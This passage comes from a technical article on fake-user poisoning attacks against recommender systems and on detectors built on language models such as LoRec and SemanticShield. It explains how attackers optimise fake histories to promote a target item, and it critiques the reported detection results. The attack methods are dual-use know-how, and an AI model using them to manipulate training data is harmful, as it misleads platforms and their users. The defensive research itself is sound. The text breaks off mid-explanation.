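# Detecting injected fake users with language models and limiting their influence on training

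## How fake users poison a recommender, and why older detectors miss new attacks

A recommender system is a model that learns from users' past behaviour which items to show them next. Shops, app stores, music services and news sites use them to pick a few items for each person from very large catalogues. The training data come from ordinary accounts, so anyone who can register an account can add to the data. A fake user is an account that an attacker creates or controls to add its behaviour to the training data. A poisoning attack adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, usually by recommending one chosen product, the target item, to more people.

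Researchers have tried to detect fake users for about two decades, mostly with fixed rules or classifiers trained on labelled examples of earlier attacks. In *LoRec*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed adding a large language model's assessment of each account and giving suspicious accounts less weight in training. They argue that this is needed because older methods stop only the attacks their designers already knew. That claim about older methods is largely right, though they fail for more than one reason.

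Fake accounts are common. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and in a report filed under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people that quarter. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports 1.1 billion rejected account creations in 2025 and nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews, out of some 1.3 billion, and mentions bot networks that manipulate charts. Amazon reports blocking hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025 and more than 275 million in 2024. Google's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million policy-violating reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion.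 These are the companies' own counts of what they caught, and none of them separates accounts made to steer recommendations from accounts made for spam or payment fraud. They show that people make fake accounts in bulk, but not how often anyone poisons a recommender.

### Learning from histories

A recommender learns from a table with one row per user and one column per item. A cell holds 1 if the user bought, clicked or watched the item, and 0 if the platform has no record of this. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), an attack study, places the fake users' rows below the genuine ones in the same table. Training produces a score for each pair of user and item, and the system shows each user the items with the highest scores. A sequential recommender also uses the order of events and predicts which item comes next. It represents every item by an embedding, a list of numbers, and training adjusts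 these numbers until the items that came next score high and other items score low.

A simple counting example shows the weakness. A bookshop has ten genuine users. Eight have read the same bestseller, and each of them has also read one book that no other user has. The other two have both read a travel guide, plus one other book each. The shop scores an unread book by counting the reading histories that contain both it and a book the user has read. For each reader of the bestseller, seven books score one, and a poetry pamphlet that nobody has read scores zero. An attacker then registers two accounts, each holding the bestseller and the pamphlet. The pamphlet now scores two for all eight readers of the bestseller and goes to the top of their lists. The two travel guide readers share no book with the fake accounts, so their recommendations do not change.

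The pamphlet won because there was so little genuine evidence. If four of the eight users had shared a second book, that book would have scored four for the other four users, and the attacker would have needed five accounts to outscore it for them. Real recommenders learn embeddings instead of counting pairs, but they have the same weakness, because when no genuine user has interacted with an item, all of its positive examples come from the attacker.

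*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on a neural recommender. On MovieLens-100K, a film-rating dataset with 943 users, the researchers added about 47 fake users, equal to 5% of the genuine ones. Obscure films had been in no genuine user's top ten, and after the attack they were in the top ten of 2.06% of genuine users, or about 19 people. On a sparser music dataset, the same share of fake users raised this figure from 0.03% to 1.61% for obscure artists and from 0.24% to 2.43% for randomly chosen ones. The obscure artists still reached fewer users, but their exposure grew by a much larger factor. Huang and colleagues suggest that an obscure item has few related items rising with it and competing for the same places, and that sparse data make the trained model less stable. They did not test either explanation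 separately.

### The attacker's two nested problems

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. In Huang and colleagues' model, the attacker wants the target item to appear on as many genuine users' recommendation lists as possible. The attacker can see users' ratings, since sites such as Amazon and Yelp publish them, and may or may not know the recommender's architecture. The attacker can register a limited number of accounts and have each rate a limited number of other items, called filler items, because an account with an enormous history would stand out. *AlignPoison* (2026) sets similar limits for attacks on newer generative recommenders. This attacker can inject a small share of user histories, view the catalogue and query the live system, but cannot change item descriptions or the system's instructions.

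Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write the attack as one optimisation inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\max_{D_{\text{fake}}} \; E_t(\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D_{\text{real}} \cup D_{\text{fake}})$$

In the inner problem, the platform picks the model parameters θ that minimise its training loss L on all its data, real and fake. In the outer problem, the attacker picks the fake data so that the resulting model gives the target item t the greatest exposure E. Every change to a fake history changes the trained model, so an exact solution would require retraining it repeatedly. Attackers therefore approximate, usually by training a stand-in model of their own, called a surrogate. They can also work with incomplete data. On a film dataset of 6,040 users, Huang and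 colleagues' attack reached 0.92% of genuine users when it had 30% of the ratings and 0.99% when it had them all.

The simplest attacks skip the optimisation. A random attack fills each fake history with items drawn at random. A bandwagon attack draws some of the filler from the most popular items, so that the fake users overlap with many genuine ones, as they did in the bookshop. Optimisation-based attacks, such as Huang and colleagues' attack, which later papers call the DP attack, work on the nested problem directly and choose filler according to what a surrogate predicts. For obscure films at 5% fake users, the DP attack reached 2.06% of genuine users, compared with 0.25% for the random attack and 0.24% for the bandwagon attack.

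Other attackers learn to build fake histories from feedback or examples. PoisonRec uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. It treats a fake user's clicks as a series of decisions and rewards them when the target item appears on more recommendation lists. CopyAttack uses a similar reward to choose which real profiles to copy from one domain into another. AUSH and LegUP train one network to produce fake profiles and another to tell them from real ones, until the fakes resemble genuine histories. Language models can now generate fake users as well.

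Most of these experiments give the attacker a large number of fake accounts. Wang and colleagues point out that controlling enough accounts to equal even 1% of a platform's users is expensive; on a service with ten million users, it means 100,000 accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025) tests attacks at 0.05% and 0.1%, and the smaller one used five fake accounts. Smaller attacks reach fewer people, but they are also harder to detect: the simple statistical detector in that study separated fake from genuine users less well at 0.05% than at 0.1% in every setting tested.

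### Removing, down-weighting and keeping score

A defender who suspects an account is fake can delete it before training (hard removal) or keep it and multiply its part of the training loss by a small number (down-weighting). In both cases, the platform minimises the sum of w<sub>u</sub>ℓ<sub>u</sub> over all users, where ℓ<sub>u</sub> is the loss on user u's history and w<sub>u</sub> is that user's weight. The weight is 1 for an ordinary user, a small number for a down-weighted user, and 0 for a removed user.

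In the bookshop, a weight of 0.1 on each fake account cuts the pamphlet's score from 2 to 0.2, well below the genuine books, and the attacker would need eleven such accounts to get it back on top. The choice between deleting accounts and reducing their weight matters most when the defender mistakes a genuine user for a fake one. If that user is the only reader of some book, deleting the account removes the book from the data, while a weight of 0.1 keeps it there with less influence.

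This example illustrates the usual measures. A platform has 1,000 genuine users, none of whom has the target item, and 10 fake users. A detector flags 8 of the fake users and 50 of the genuine ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | Fake users as a share of all genuine users | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| Target hit ratio (T-HR@k) | Share of genuine users without the target item whose top k recommendations include it | 20 users see it in their top 50, so T-HR@50 is 2% |
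| Detection rate | Share of fake users that the detector flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False alarm rate | Share of genuine users that the detector wrongly flags | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| Recommendation consistency | How close ordinary accuracy stays to its level on clean data | A fall in accuracy from 10% to 9.5% gives 95% |

A lower target hit ratio means a better defence. A related score, T-NDCG@k, also accounts for how high the target item ranks. Ordinary accuracy here means the share of users whose actual next item, held back from training, appears in their top k.

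Although the detector in the example has respectable rates, 50 of the 58 accounts it flags are genuine, because genuine users far outnumber fake ones. This imbalance also makes overall classification accuracy misleading. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) gives the case of five fake users in a hundred, where a detector that flags nobody is 95% accurate.

### Training against the wrong enemy

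Adversarial training tries to toughen the model without identifying anyone. In its standard form for recommenders, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), the training procedure looks for the small change δ to the model's parameters that does most damage, then adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low in spite of it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta + \delta)$$

Adversarial training assumes an attacker who wants recommendations in general to get worse, but someone promoting a product doesn't have that goal. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MIND, a news dataset, the undefended recommender placed the right next article in its top ten for 11.29% of users on clean data, 11.12% under a bandwagon attack and 11.44% under the DP attack. An attack can succeed while barely changing this overall accuracy, which is what adversarial training protects.

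*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) counters that promotion attacks also inevitably raise users' recommendation error, and derives a benefit from adversarial training under poisoning in a simplified statistical model. Measurements give this some support. On Zhang and colleagues' data from Amazon video-game reviews, with a 1% budget, APR cut T-HR@50 from 0.889% to 0.377% under a random attack, and by a similar proportion under one optimisation-based attack. Under the DP attack, it barely lowered T-HR@50, from 0.458% to 0.449%. Adversarial training therefore protects against some attacks, but the defender cannot know in advance which ones.

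APR also reduces accuracy. On MIND with no attack, it lowered the share of correct top-ten predictions from 11.29% to 10.25%. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) attributes part of this trade-off to applying equally large disturbances to every user, and proposes accounting for how vulnerable each user is.

### Why detectors miss

Detection relies on fake users differing from genuine ones in a way the defender can specify or learn beforehand. Some detectors train a classifier on labelled fakes, some look for unusual clusters of accounts, and some score each account by rules about suspicious behaviour. Typical signs are ratings far from an item's average, or a group of suspect accounts that all give the same item the top rating.

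A classifier trained on bandwagon attacks learns to detect popular filler items alongside an item that does not belong with them. The DP attack takes its filler from a surrogate's predictions and avoids repeating the same items, so much of that pattern is missing. It also undermines GraphRfi, a detector that relies on fake behaviour being hard to predict. When trained on bandwagon attacks, GraphRfi lowered T-HR@50 on MIND from 0.259% to 0.206% under a bandwagon attack, but under the DP attack T-HR@50 rose from 0.099% to 0.123%. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a much wider gap between attacks, with one detector catching 92% of PoisonRec's fake users on MovieLens-100K but about 35% of those from the paper's new attack.

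Detectors can also miss many fake users from an attack they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attack, using 300 genuine users and 300 fake ones made by that attack. For the older attacks, the rates of missed fake users and wrongly flagged genuine users mostly stayed under 5%. For the attack they designed themselves, the classifier missed between 23% and 38% of the fake users and wrongly flagged about 13% of genuine ones. At a 1% budget on MovieLens-100K, those rates would mean catching roughly six fake accounts and wrongly flagging 120 genuine users. With a 5% budget and randomly chosen target films, removing everyone flagged reduced exposure from 1.51% to 0.67%, which was still above the 0.25% before the attack.

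Older detectors can also miss small attacks of kinds that are already known. In tests from *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?*, a detector trained on partly labelled data found no fake users at a 1% budget on data from the review site Douban. Another detector, which needs no labels, found hardly any on a second dataset, whatever the attack or budget.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* that traditional defences are limited because they depend on rules of thumb and labelled fraud, and that the general knowledge in language models can help overcome both limits. This knowledge could plausibly help detect new kinds of attack, but it is less clear why it would help with a fake history that closely resembles a real one.

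## Asking a language model whether a user is fake

The table of ones and zeros that a recommender learns from contains no words. Two accounts that each hold five popular items and one obscure item can look almost identical there, even if one belongs to a shopper preparing for a baby and the other holds unrelated items. The shop's catalogue has a title for every item, and often a description, a brand or a genre. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave this text to a language model, one user at a time, and asked it whether the user was genuine.

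*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) proves that when fake and genuine users look the same in the data a detector receives, no detector, however complex, can beat chance on that data. This is a reason to try a language model, because titles and descriptions might supply the missing differences. But the proof applies to language models too. Li and colleagues' prompt lists a user's items and their features but omits star ratings, dates and other users' histories, so the model cannot detect, for example, that forty accounts appeared on the same afternoon.

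### From a history to a verdict

Suppose an attacker controls an account at a clothing shop and wants to promote reflective ankle bands from a brand with almost no customers. The account has bought the ankle bands and five items that sell well: a pack of newborn sleepsuits, men's steel-toe boots in size 13, a lace bridal veil, a child's ballet slippers, and fly-fishing waders. Popularity counts would show only that one of the six items is obscure, which is true of many genuine shoppers.

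The fixed part of Li and colleagues' prompt tells the model to act as a behavioural auditor in a recommender system under attack, describes how genuine users of that service behave, and asks for detailed reasoning and a judgement in a set format. The rest of the prompt lists the user's items with their features. For the clothing shop, the description of genuine users might be that they tend to return to a few kinds of product and often buy for their families. The model might reply that the six items suit several different people and no single occasion, and that the ankle bands are unrelated to the rest. It might then rate the account 2 out of 5, where 5 means most likely genuine.

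That verdict could be wrong about a real person with the same history. A builder who fishes, has a new baby and a daughter in ballet class, and is helping to plan a sister's wedding could have bought the first five items. The same person might want the ankle bands for cycling to work. The verdict depends on how well the items go together, and real households buy some odd combinations.

The model's output can be a score, a label or an embedding. With a score, the platform can choose the threshold. Counting a 3 as fake, as well as a 1 or a 2, would catch more fake users but also flag more genuine ones. A score of 2 does not mean a 40% chance of being genuine unless someone has checked the scores against known cases. A label, Real or Fake, gives the platform a decision without an adjustable threshold. An embedding of the user's history does not classify the user, so a separate classifier has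 to learn which embeddings go with fake users, as in Zhang and colleagues' LoRec. That classifier needs labelled examples, so the method again depends partly on known attacks.

### Two filters before the audit

Li and colleagues do not put every user to the language model. To save work, they first apply two cheap filters that use only behaviour. The similarity filter compresses each user's row of the table into fewer numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the main differences between rows. It then compares every pair of users, and flags anyone whose similarity s to some other user exceeds a threshold δ. The popularity filter flags anyone whose history consists of obscure items to at least a share τ:

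$$S_{\text{sim}} = \{u : s(u,v) > \delta \text{ for some } v \neq u\} \qquad S_{\text{unpop}} = \left\{u : \frac{|I(u) \cap I_{\text{unpop}}|}{|I(u)|} \ge \tau\right\}$$

Here I(u) is the set of items in user u's history, and I<sub>unpop</sub> is the set of the least popular items in the catalogue. The system sends any user flagged by at least one filter to the language model and treats everyone else as genuine.

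Only 17% of the clothing account's items are obscure, so it would pass a popularity threshold of, say, 30%. It would probably also pass the similarity filter if the attacker's other accounts each shared just two of the six items with it. The language model would then never receive the account's history, however strange the combination of items.

The language model in SemanticShield can only clear users whom the filters have flagged, so every fake user that the system catches has already triggered a fixed rule about behaviour. SemanticShield is therefore limited evidence of how well language models detect fake users. Li and colleagues criticise older detectors for relying on such rules, but their own system still uses them to find suspects and uses the language model to reduce false alarms. This is useful because the filters can then be set to flag users more readily. On MovieLens-1M, a film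 dataset, the filters flagged nearly all the fake users and a small fraction of the genuine ones over a wide range of thresholds. Li and colleagues show this only for that dataset and only as an average over six attacks.

### Training a small model to give the answer

Li and colleagues tried two language models as the auditor. One was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, which they used without training it on any attacks. It scores each flagged user from 1 to 5, and the system counts anyone who scores below 3 as fake.

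The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has only 1.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues kept its task simple by asking for a label instead of a score, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The resulting detector is called SemanticShield. They created the training data by running each of six attack methods three times on each of three datasets, with unpopular, popular and randomly chosen target items. This produced 54 groups of fake users, and they added an equal number of genuine users.

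During training, the model writes several answers about the same user, and each answer earns the sum of four rewards. The first is for following the required format. The second, for clarity, goes to reasoning set out in numbered steps. The third penalises reasoning that contradicts the final label, such as an explanation that the user is fake followed by the answer Real. The fourth, which matters most, depends on whether the label is right:

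$$r_{\text{task}} = \begin{cases} +R_1 & \text{if the label is correct} \\ -R_1 & \text{if a genuine user is labelled Fake} \\ -R_2 & \text{if a fake user is labelled Real} \end{cases} \qquad R_2 > R_1 > 0$$

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. For example, suppose the model gives four answers about a fake user, three Fake and one Real, with R<sub>1</sub> = 1, R<sub>2</sub> = 2 and the other rewards equal. The task rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −2, with an average of 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong one is 2.25 below it. The method rescales these differences and makes the better answers more likely and the worse one less likely, while a further term keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. If all four answers had been correct, their task rewards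 would have equalled the average and had no effect on training.

The heavier penalty for missed fakes makes the model readier to accuse. If it puts the chance that a user is fake at p, the answer Fake earns R<sub>1</sub>(2p − 1) on average and the answer Real earns R<sub>1</sub>(1 − p) − R<sub>2</sub>p. Fake is the better answer whenever

$$p > \frac{2R_1}{3R_1 + R_2}$$

This threshold is 50% when the penalties are equal and drops to 40% when R<sub>2</sub> is twice R<sub>1</sub>. The training data also make the model more likely to label a user fake, because half of the users in them are fake, a far larger share than on any ordinary platform.

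The clarity reward uses a simple text pattern to check for numbered steps, so a model can earn it with steps that are false. Li and colleagues measured whether the labels were right, but not whether the written reasons were. A platform that wanted to show those reasons to a suspended user would need to check them separately.

### Results on six attacks

The tests used MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and about 3,900 films; a version of the news dataset MIND with 50,000 users; and Amazon clothing reviews from the 10,560 most active users. The attacks included random, bandwagon, PoisonRec and three more recent methods, GTA, PipAttack and CLeaR. Li and colleagues set the number of fake users at 1% of the genuine ones and gave each fake user as many items as the average genuine user, which is about 166 films on MovieLens-1M if every rating counts. A history that long provides far more evidence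 than the six purchases at the clothing shop, and many accounts on real platforms have only a few items.

Each cell below gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate, averaged over the six attacks. The first four detectors are older methods that use only behaviour.

| Detector | MovieLens-1M | MIND | Amazon clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21.39% / 16.79% | 34.17% / 44.22% | 26.39% / 31.68% |
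| GAGE | 40.28% / 24.87% | 83.33% / 5.25% | 88.89% / 6.46% |
| DGA-MFCA | 58.89% / 10.06% | 81.39% / 17.09% | 65.00% / 7.65% |
| CBS | 95.00% / 1.59% | 86.39% / 1.67% | 76.94% / 1.77% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, untuned | 92.70% / 0.72% | 86.08% / 0.97% | 91.60% / 2.29% |
| SemanticShield, tuned | 100% / 0.07% | 99.44% / 0.24% | 99.72% / 0.51% |

On MovieLens-1M, CBS missed 3 of about 60 fake users and wrongly flagged 96 genuine ones. The untuned Llama model missed between 4 and 5 and wrongly flagged about 43. SemanticShield missed none and wrongly flagged about 4.

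SemanticShield's results are excellent, but all six attacks were in its training data. The untuned model is a better test of whether general knowledge helps, because Li and colleagues never trained it on labelled fakes. It did about as well as CBS, a method from 2015 that traces how anomalous behaviour spreads between users and items. CBS caught slightly more fake users on MovieLens-1M, the two caught the same share on MIND, and the language model caught many more on the clothing dataset. The language model raised about half as many false alarms as CBS on the first two datasets and somewhat more on the clothing dataset.

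CBS had one serious failure, catching 26.67% of PoisonRec's fake users on the clothing data, where the untuned language model caught 95%. In every other test, CBS caught at least 78.33%. The language model fell below that rate in three tests, and its lowest was 68.97%, against PipAttack on MIND. Results for GAGE and DGA-MFCA, which look for groups of colluding accounts, varied much more. On MovieLens-1M, GAGE caught every fake user from the bandwagon attack and none from the random attack.

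Such comparisons depend heavily on which attacks are used. *AlignPoison* tested its own attack against the same 2015 method, which it calls FAP. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the method caught at most 1.2% of the fake users. CBS's 95% on MovieLens-1M is therefore a result for six particular attacks and may not hold for others. The same is true of the language models' results.

The results for individual attacks also cast some doubt on the explanation that the language model detects fake users mainly by spotting items that do not fit together. If that were so, histories drawn at random should be the easiest to catch. The untuned model caught 98.31% of them on the clothing data, but only 85% on MIND, where it caught 98.33% of those made by GTA, an optimised attack. On MovieLens-1M it caught 89.66% of random histories, its lowest rate for any attack on that dataset. This may be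 because people watch and read more widely than they shop, so a random list of films looks less strange than a random list of clothes.

Li and colleagues could have tested the role of item text by replacing the titles with meaningless codes and running the audit again. If detection stayed high, the model would have to be using something else, such as the length of the list. Their additional experiments vary the filter thresholds and compare the small model before and after training. Training improved the model greatly, and it then labelled more than 95% of the flagged users correctly on every dataset, but this comparison does not show whether the titles helped.

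With about 60 fake users on MovieLens-1M, each miss lowers the detection rate by 1.7 percentage points. Even if the fake users were independent cases, catching all 60 would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 5%. They provide less evidence than that, because fake users from one attack share a method and a set of targets. SemanticShield's detection rates on the other two datasets are also exact multiples of 1/60, although 1% of the users in those datasets would be 500 and about 106. Those tests seem to have used about 60 fake users as well, with either an attack budget below 1% or only a sample of the genuine users.

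Detecting fake users is only useful if the target item then reaches fewer people, and Li and colleagues did not report whether it did. They measured the ordinary accuracy of each user's top 50 recommendations. On MovieLens-1M, this was 34.65% on clean data, 34.34% under attack and 34.50% with SemanticShield. On MIND, it was 11.54%, 11.51% and 11.50%, so the defended system was no more accurate than the attacked one. The attacks did noticeable damage only on the clothing data, where accuracy fell from 2.57% to 2.47% and SemanticShield brought it back to 2.55%. A promotion attack can succeed with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, so these figures are little help in judging whether SemanticShield protects against one. It detected nearly all the fake users, and removing them would very likely have reduced the target items' exposure, but by an unknown amount.

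### How new the two unseen attacks were

Li and colleagues also tested SemanticShield on GOAT, the attack introduced in *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?*, and FedRecAttack, which was designed for recommenders that train on users' own devices. Neither attack was in its training data. SemanticShield caught every fake user from both attacks on MovieLens-1M. On MIND it caught 100% for GOAT and 98.33% for FedRecAttack, and on the clothing dataset it caught 96.67% for GOAT and 98.33% for FedRecAttack. If each test had 60 fake users, it would have missed 4 out of 360. False alarm rates stayed between 0.07% and 0.51%, about the same as for the attacks in training.

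This is good evidence that the tuned model had not simply memorised six patterns, but weaker evidence that language models catch attacks that other detectors miss. Li and colleagues did not run CBS or any other older detector on GOAT or FedRecAttack, so CBS might have caught them too. The two filters must also have flagged almost all the fake users in both attacks from their behaviour, because the language model could not have caught them otherwise. An attack whose fake users pass the filters would be a harder test.

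The test also used the same datasets as training, so the model had already learned what genuine histories on each of them look like. The false alarm rates on MovieLens-1M correspond to whole numbers of users out of roughly 6,040, the entire dataset, which suggests that Li and colleagues split users' histories into training and test parts and did not set aside separate users. If so, some genuine users in the test had already appeared in training, labeled Real. A test on a fourth dataset, with no further training, would show how much of the low false alarm rate carries over to a new platform.

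### What language models remember of MovieLens-1M

MovieLens-1M has been public for two decades, and its files are on many websites from which developers collect training text. A language model that remembered the genuine histories could recognise them without judging whether they looked real. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the dataset nine models could reproduce in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* They gave each model a few example records and then asked it to complete others: a film's title from its number; a user's gender, age, occupation and postcode from the user's number; and the next film in a numbered user's history. They counted only exact matches.

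| Model | Next films in histories | User records | Film titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.37% | 16.52% | 80.76% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 8.32% | 15.30% | 15.09% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 6.83% | 15.81% | 8.01% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 6.22% | 13.26% | 2.68% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 6.49% | 10.98% | 1.93% |

Di Palma and colleagues did not test either of the models used in the SemanticShield experiments. The closest model they tested was Llama-3.1 70B, a successor to the untuned auditor.

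Other tests found much less memorization of user data. Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, used a program to search for the best prompts. They recovered more film titles than Di Palma and colleagues had, up to 18.1% from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 26% from the 3-billion one, but less than 0.1% of the user and rating records. They also trained a probe on the smaller model's internal activity. It distinguished real film titles from invented ones with at least 92% accuracy, but did little better than guessing on user and rating records. Colacicco and colleagues note that the probe may have detected whether a title sounded real rather than whether the model had seen the dataset.

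*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) reports the experiment closest to an audit. It gave each model all but the last item of a user's history and asked for the missing one. On MovieLens-1M, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Mistral and GPT-OSS-120B named the missing item for about 0.03%, 0.18% and 0.22% of users. On a book dataset and a beauty products dataset, it found no measurable memorization. Di Palma and colleagues had supplied the user's number, which may have served as a cue. SemanticShield's prompt includes items and their features but no user number, so these lower rates are probably the better guide.

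Memory of genuine histories could make the false alarm rate look too low, because the model might pass users it recognises without assessing the evidence. The effect is probably small. If the untuned model had memorised 7% of the genuine users and never flagged any of them, its overall false alarm rate of 0.72% would correspond to 0.77% among the rest. Memory could hardly have inflated the detection rate directly, because the researchers generated the fake histories themselves and no model had seen them before. Memory also cannot explain SemanticShield's advantage over the older detectors on the other datasets unless models had memorised those too, which nobody has measured for MIND.

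An auditing model needs information about a film to judge whether it fits a user's history, so using what it learned about films in training is part of the method and not a flaw in the test. But models have less of this information about less popular films. Di Palma and colleagues found that GPT-4o could name 89.06% of the most popular fifth of the films and 63.97% of the least popular fifth, compared with 19.79% and 6.34% for Llama-3.1 405B. Attackers often promote obscure items, and a new shop may sell thousands of products that appear in no model's training data. For such items, the auditor would depend almost entirely on the descriptions in the prompt. Tests on MovieLens-1M cannot show how well that works, because its item text is little more than title, genre and year.

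Memorisation can distort other uses of the dataset much more. When Di Palma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recommend films, its first choice was right for 27.96% of users, against 4.06% for the best conventional recommender. They attribute much of this lead to memorisation. However, a model that remembers more does not always recommend better. Llama-3.3 70B recovered only 2.08% of the next films in the memory test, far fewer than Llama-3.1 405B, but made better recommendations.

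### Detectors that encode text instead of asking a question

Several detectors from 2026 use a language model only to turn text into numbers. *A Large Language Model-Based Detection Method for Poisoning Attacks in Recommender Systems* introduces PAD-LLM, which uses T5, a language model from 2019, to encode each item's labels. It combines these encodings with the ratings in a three-dimensional table of users, items and labels. A neural network then searches the table for local patterns, such as a few neighbouring entries that look wrong together, and for patterns across the whole table. The network is also trained to separate its representations of genuine and fake users. The paper reports that PAD-LLM detects fake users better than earlier methods on MovieLens-1M and Amazon data under several attacks.

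PAD-LLM avoids two weaknesses of SemanticShield's design. It processes the ratings and the text together, so it can use combinations such as top ratings for unrelated items. Its language model also contributes whether or not a fixed rule has flagged the user. However, PAD-LLM does not produce a written explanation, and the network that makes the decision needs examples to learn what fake users look like. Unlike an untuned Llama model, it can audit a new kind of attack on the day it appears only if the new fake users resemble the ones in its training data.

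*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) adds the timing of reviews, which SemanticShield's prompt omits. Its detector represents users, reviews and items as points in a network, attaches embeddings of the review and item text, and records the gaps between each user's reviews. Accounts that post in a coordinated burst can then stand out even if each one's text is unremarkable. With 1% fake users, removing the timing information lowered the detector's average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged accounts that are fake, from 0.872 to 0.821. Removing all the text lowered it less, to 0.839.

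These scores are inconsistent with the false alarm rates in the same study. Against one attack that uses a language model to write reviews, TH-GNN has a false alarm rate of 4.4% and an F1 score above 0.81. Even at 5% fake users, the largest budget tested, a detector that caught every fake user at that false alarm rate would reach an F1 score of only about 0.69. Swarup and colleagues may have computed the scores on a sample with a larger share of fake users. Their comparison with SemanticShield is not a fair test of Li and colleagues' method, because the version they ran measures how far a user's reviews lie from the average review, while the original audits the items in a user's history and uses no reviews.

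A method that relies on item text must also account for who wrote it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardAgent* that merchants usually maintain their own titles and descriptions, and are often the ones who want the item promoted. GuardAgent looks for manipulated text rather than fake users. In training, a language model receives two pieces of item text, one honest and one manipulated, and has to pick out the manipulated one. After collecting a batch of mistakes, it compares the texts it confused and rewrites its list of rules, which it then applies to new text. Choosing between two texts is easier than judging one account alone, because exactly one of the two is certain to be bad. But merchant-written text is still a problem when auditing users. In the clothing shop, for example, whoever sells the ankle bands can describe them as ideal for builders, anglers and new parents.

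## Combining the language model's judgement with the recommender's own signals

A recommender learns from the order in which customers buy products, so its predictions provide a second source of evidence about an account, alongside the language model's judgement. A merchant can easily rewrite the description of the ankle bands, but has much less control over what thousands of genuine customers buy before and after them. LoRec, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the information retrieval conference SIGIR in 2024, combines the two sources in a small network called the calibrator. The calibrator estimates how likely each user is to be fake, and LoRec uses that estimate to set the user's weight in training.

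The recommender's predictions alone are a poor guide to whether a user is fake, especially when the items are rare. *Empowering Denoising Sequential Recommendation with Large Language Model Embeddings* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, removing accidental clicks and other noise from users' histories. It reports that methods using only behaviour can remove too much, especially among items with few recorded interactions. Detecting fake users involves the same difficulty, because the recommender predicts a genuine purchase of an obscure product as poorly as a fake one. The product's description might show that it goes well with the buyer's other purchases.

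### One account through the calibrator

Suppose an account at a video game shop has bought a football game for the PlayStation, a dance game for the Wii, a strategy game for the PC, and a vinyl sticker for a discontinued handheld console, in that order. The sticker comes from an unknown brand and is the attacker's target item.

The recommender has an embedding e<sub>i</sub> for the item at each position i. After each purchase, it computes a prediction embedding e′<sub>i</sub> from all the items so far. To score a possible next item, it multiplies the corresponding numbers in that item's embedding and the prediction embedding, then adds the results. For example, with two-number embeddings, the prediction after the strategy game might be (0.9, 0.1). Another strategy game at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.74, while the sticker, at (−0.2, 0.7), would score −0.11, which marks it as an unlikely next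 purchase.

The calibrator joins the two embeddings at each position into one longer list, summarises the whole sequence, and turns the summary into a probability. In slightly simplified notation:

$$x_i = [\,e_i \,;\, e'_i\,] \qquad r_u = \text{Attention}(x_1, \dots, x_n) \qquad p_u = h(r_u)$$

Here n is the number of items in user u's history, r<sub>u</sub> is the summary, h is a small neural network, and p<sub>u</sub> is the estimated probability that u is fake. The attention step is needed because detecting surprise requires information from two positions. The prediction that missed the sticker is at the strategy game's position, one place before the sticker. Self-attention updates each position with a mixture of all the others, using learned weights, so it can compare a prediction with the purchase that followed.

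The calibrator learns from examples what is suspicious instead of applying a fixed rule. GraphRfi relies on fake users' behaviour being hard to predict, but the calibrator could learn that fake users are unusually unpredictable, unusually predictable, or predictable except on one item.

Its evidence also changes as the recommender trains, so early mistakes and early successes can both reinforce themselves. If the recommender learns the fake users' pattern, the sticker becomes an expected purchase and the account starts to look normal. But if LoRec reduces the account's weight early enough, the recommender never learns the pattern well and the sticker continues to stand out.

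### The question to Llama 2

Separately, LoRec gives the account's history to Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. The prompt names the kind of service, lists the user's items in order with features such as title and category, and includes a question about how likely the user is to be a fraudster. Unlike SemanticShield's prompt, it does not describe how genuine users of the service behave.

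Llama 2 might treat the account as suspicious because few people buy products for four different machines in a row. LoRec takes Llama 2's output as an embedding, l<sub>u</sub>, rather than a written verdict, so any suspicion has to be encoded in that embedding.

The calibrator does not use l<sub>u</sub> when it computes p<sub>u</sub>. The embedding has an effect only during training, as a pattern that the calibrator's own summary r<sub>u</sub> should resemble. The training loss has three parts:

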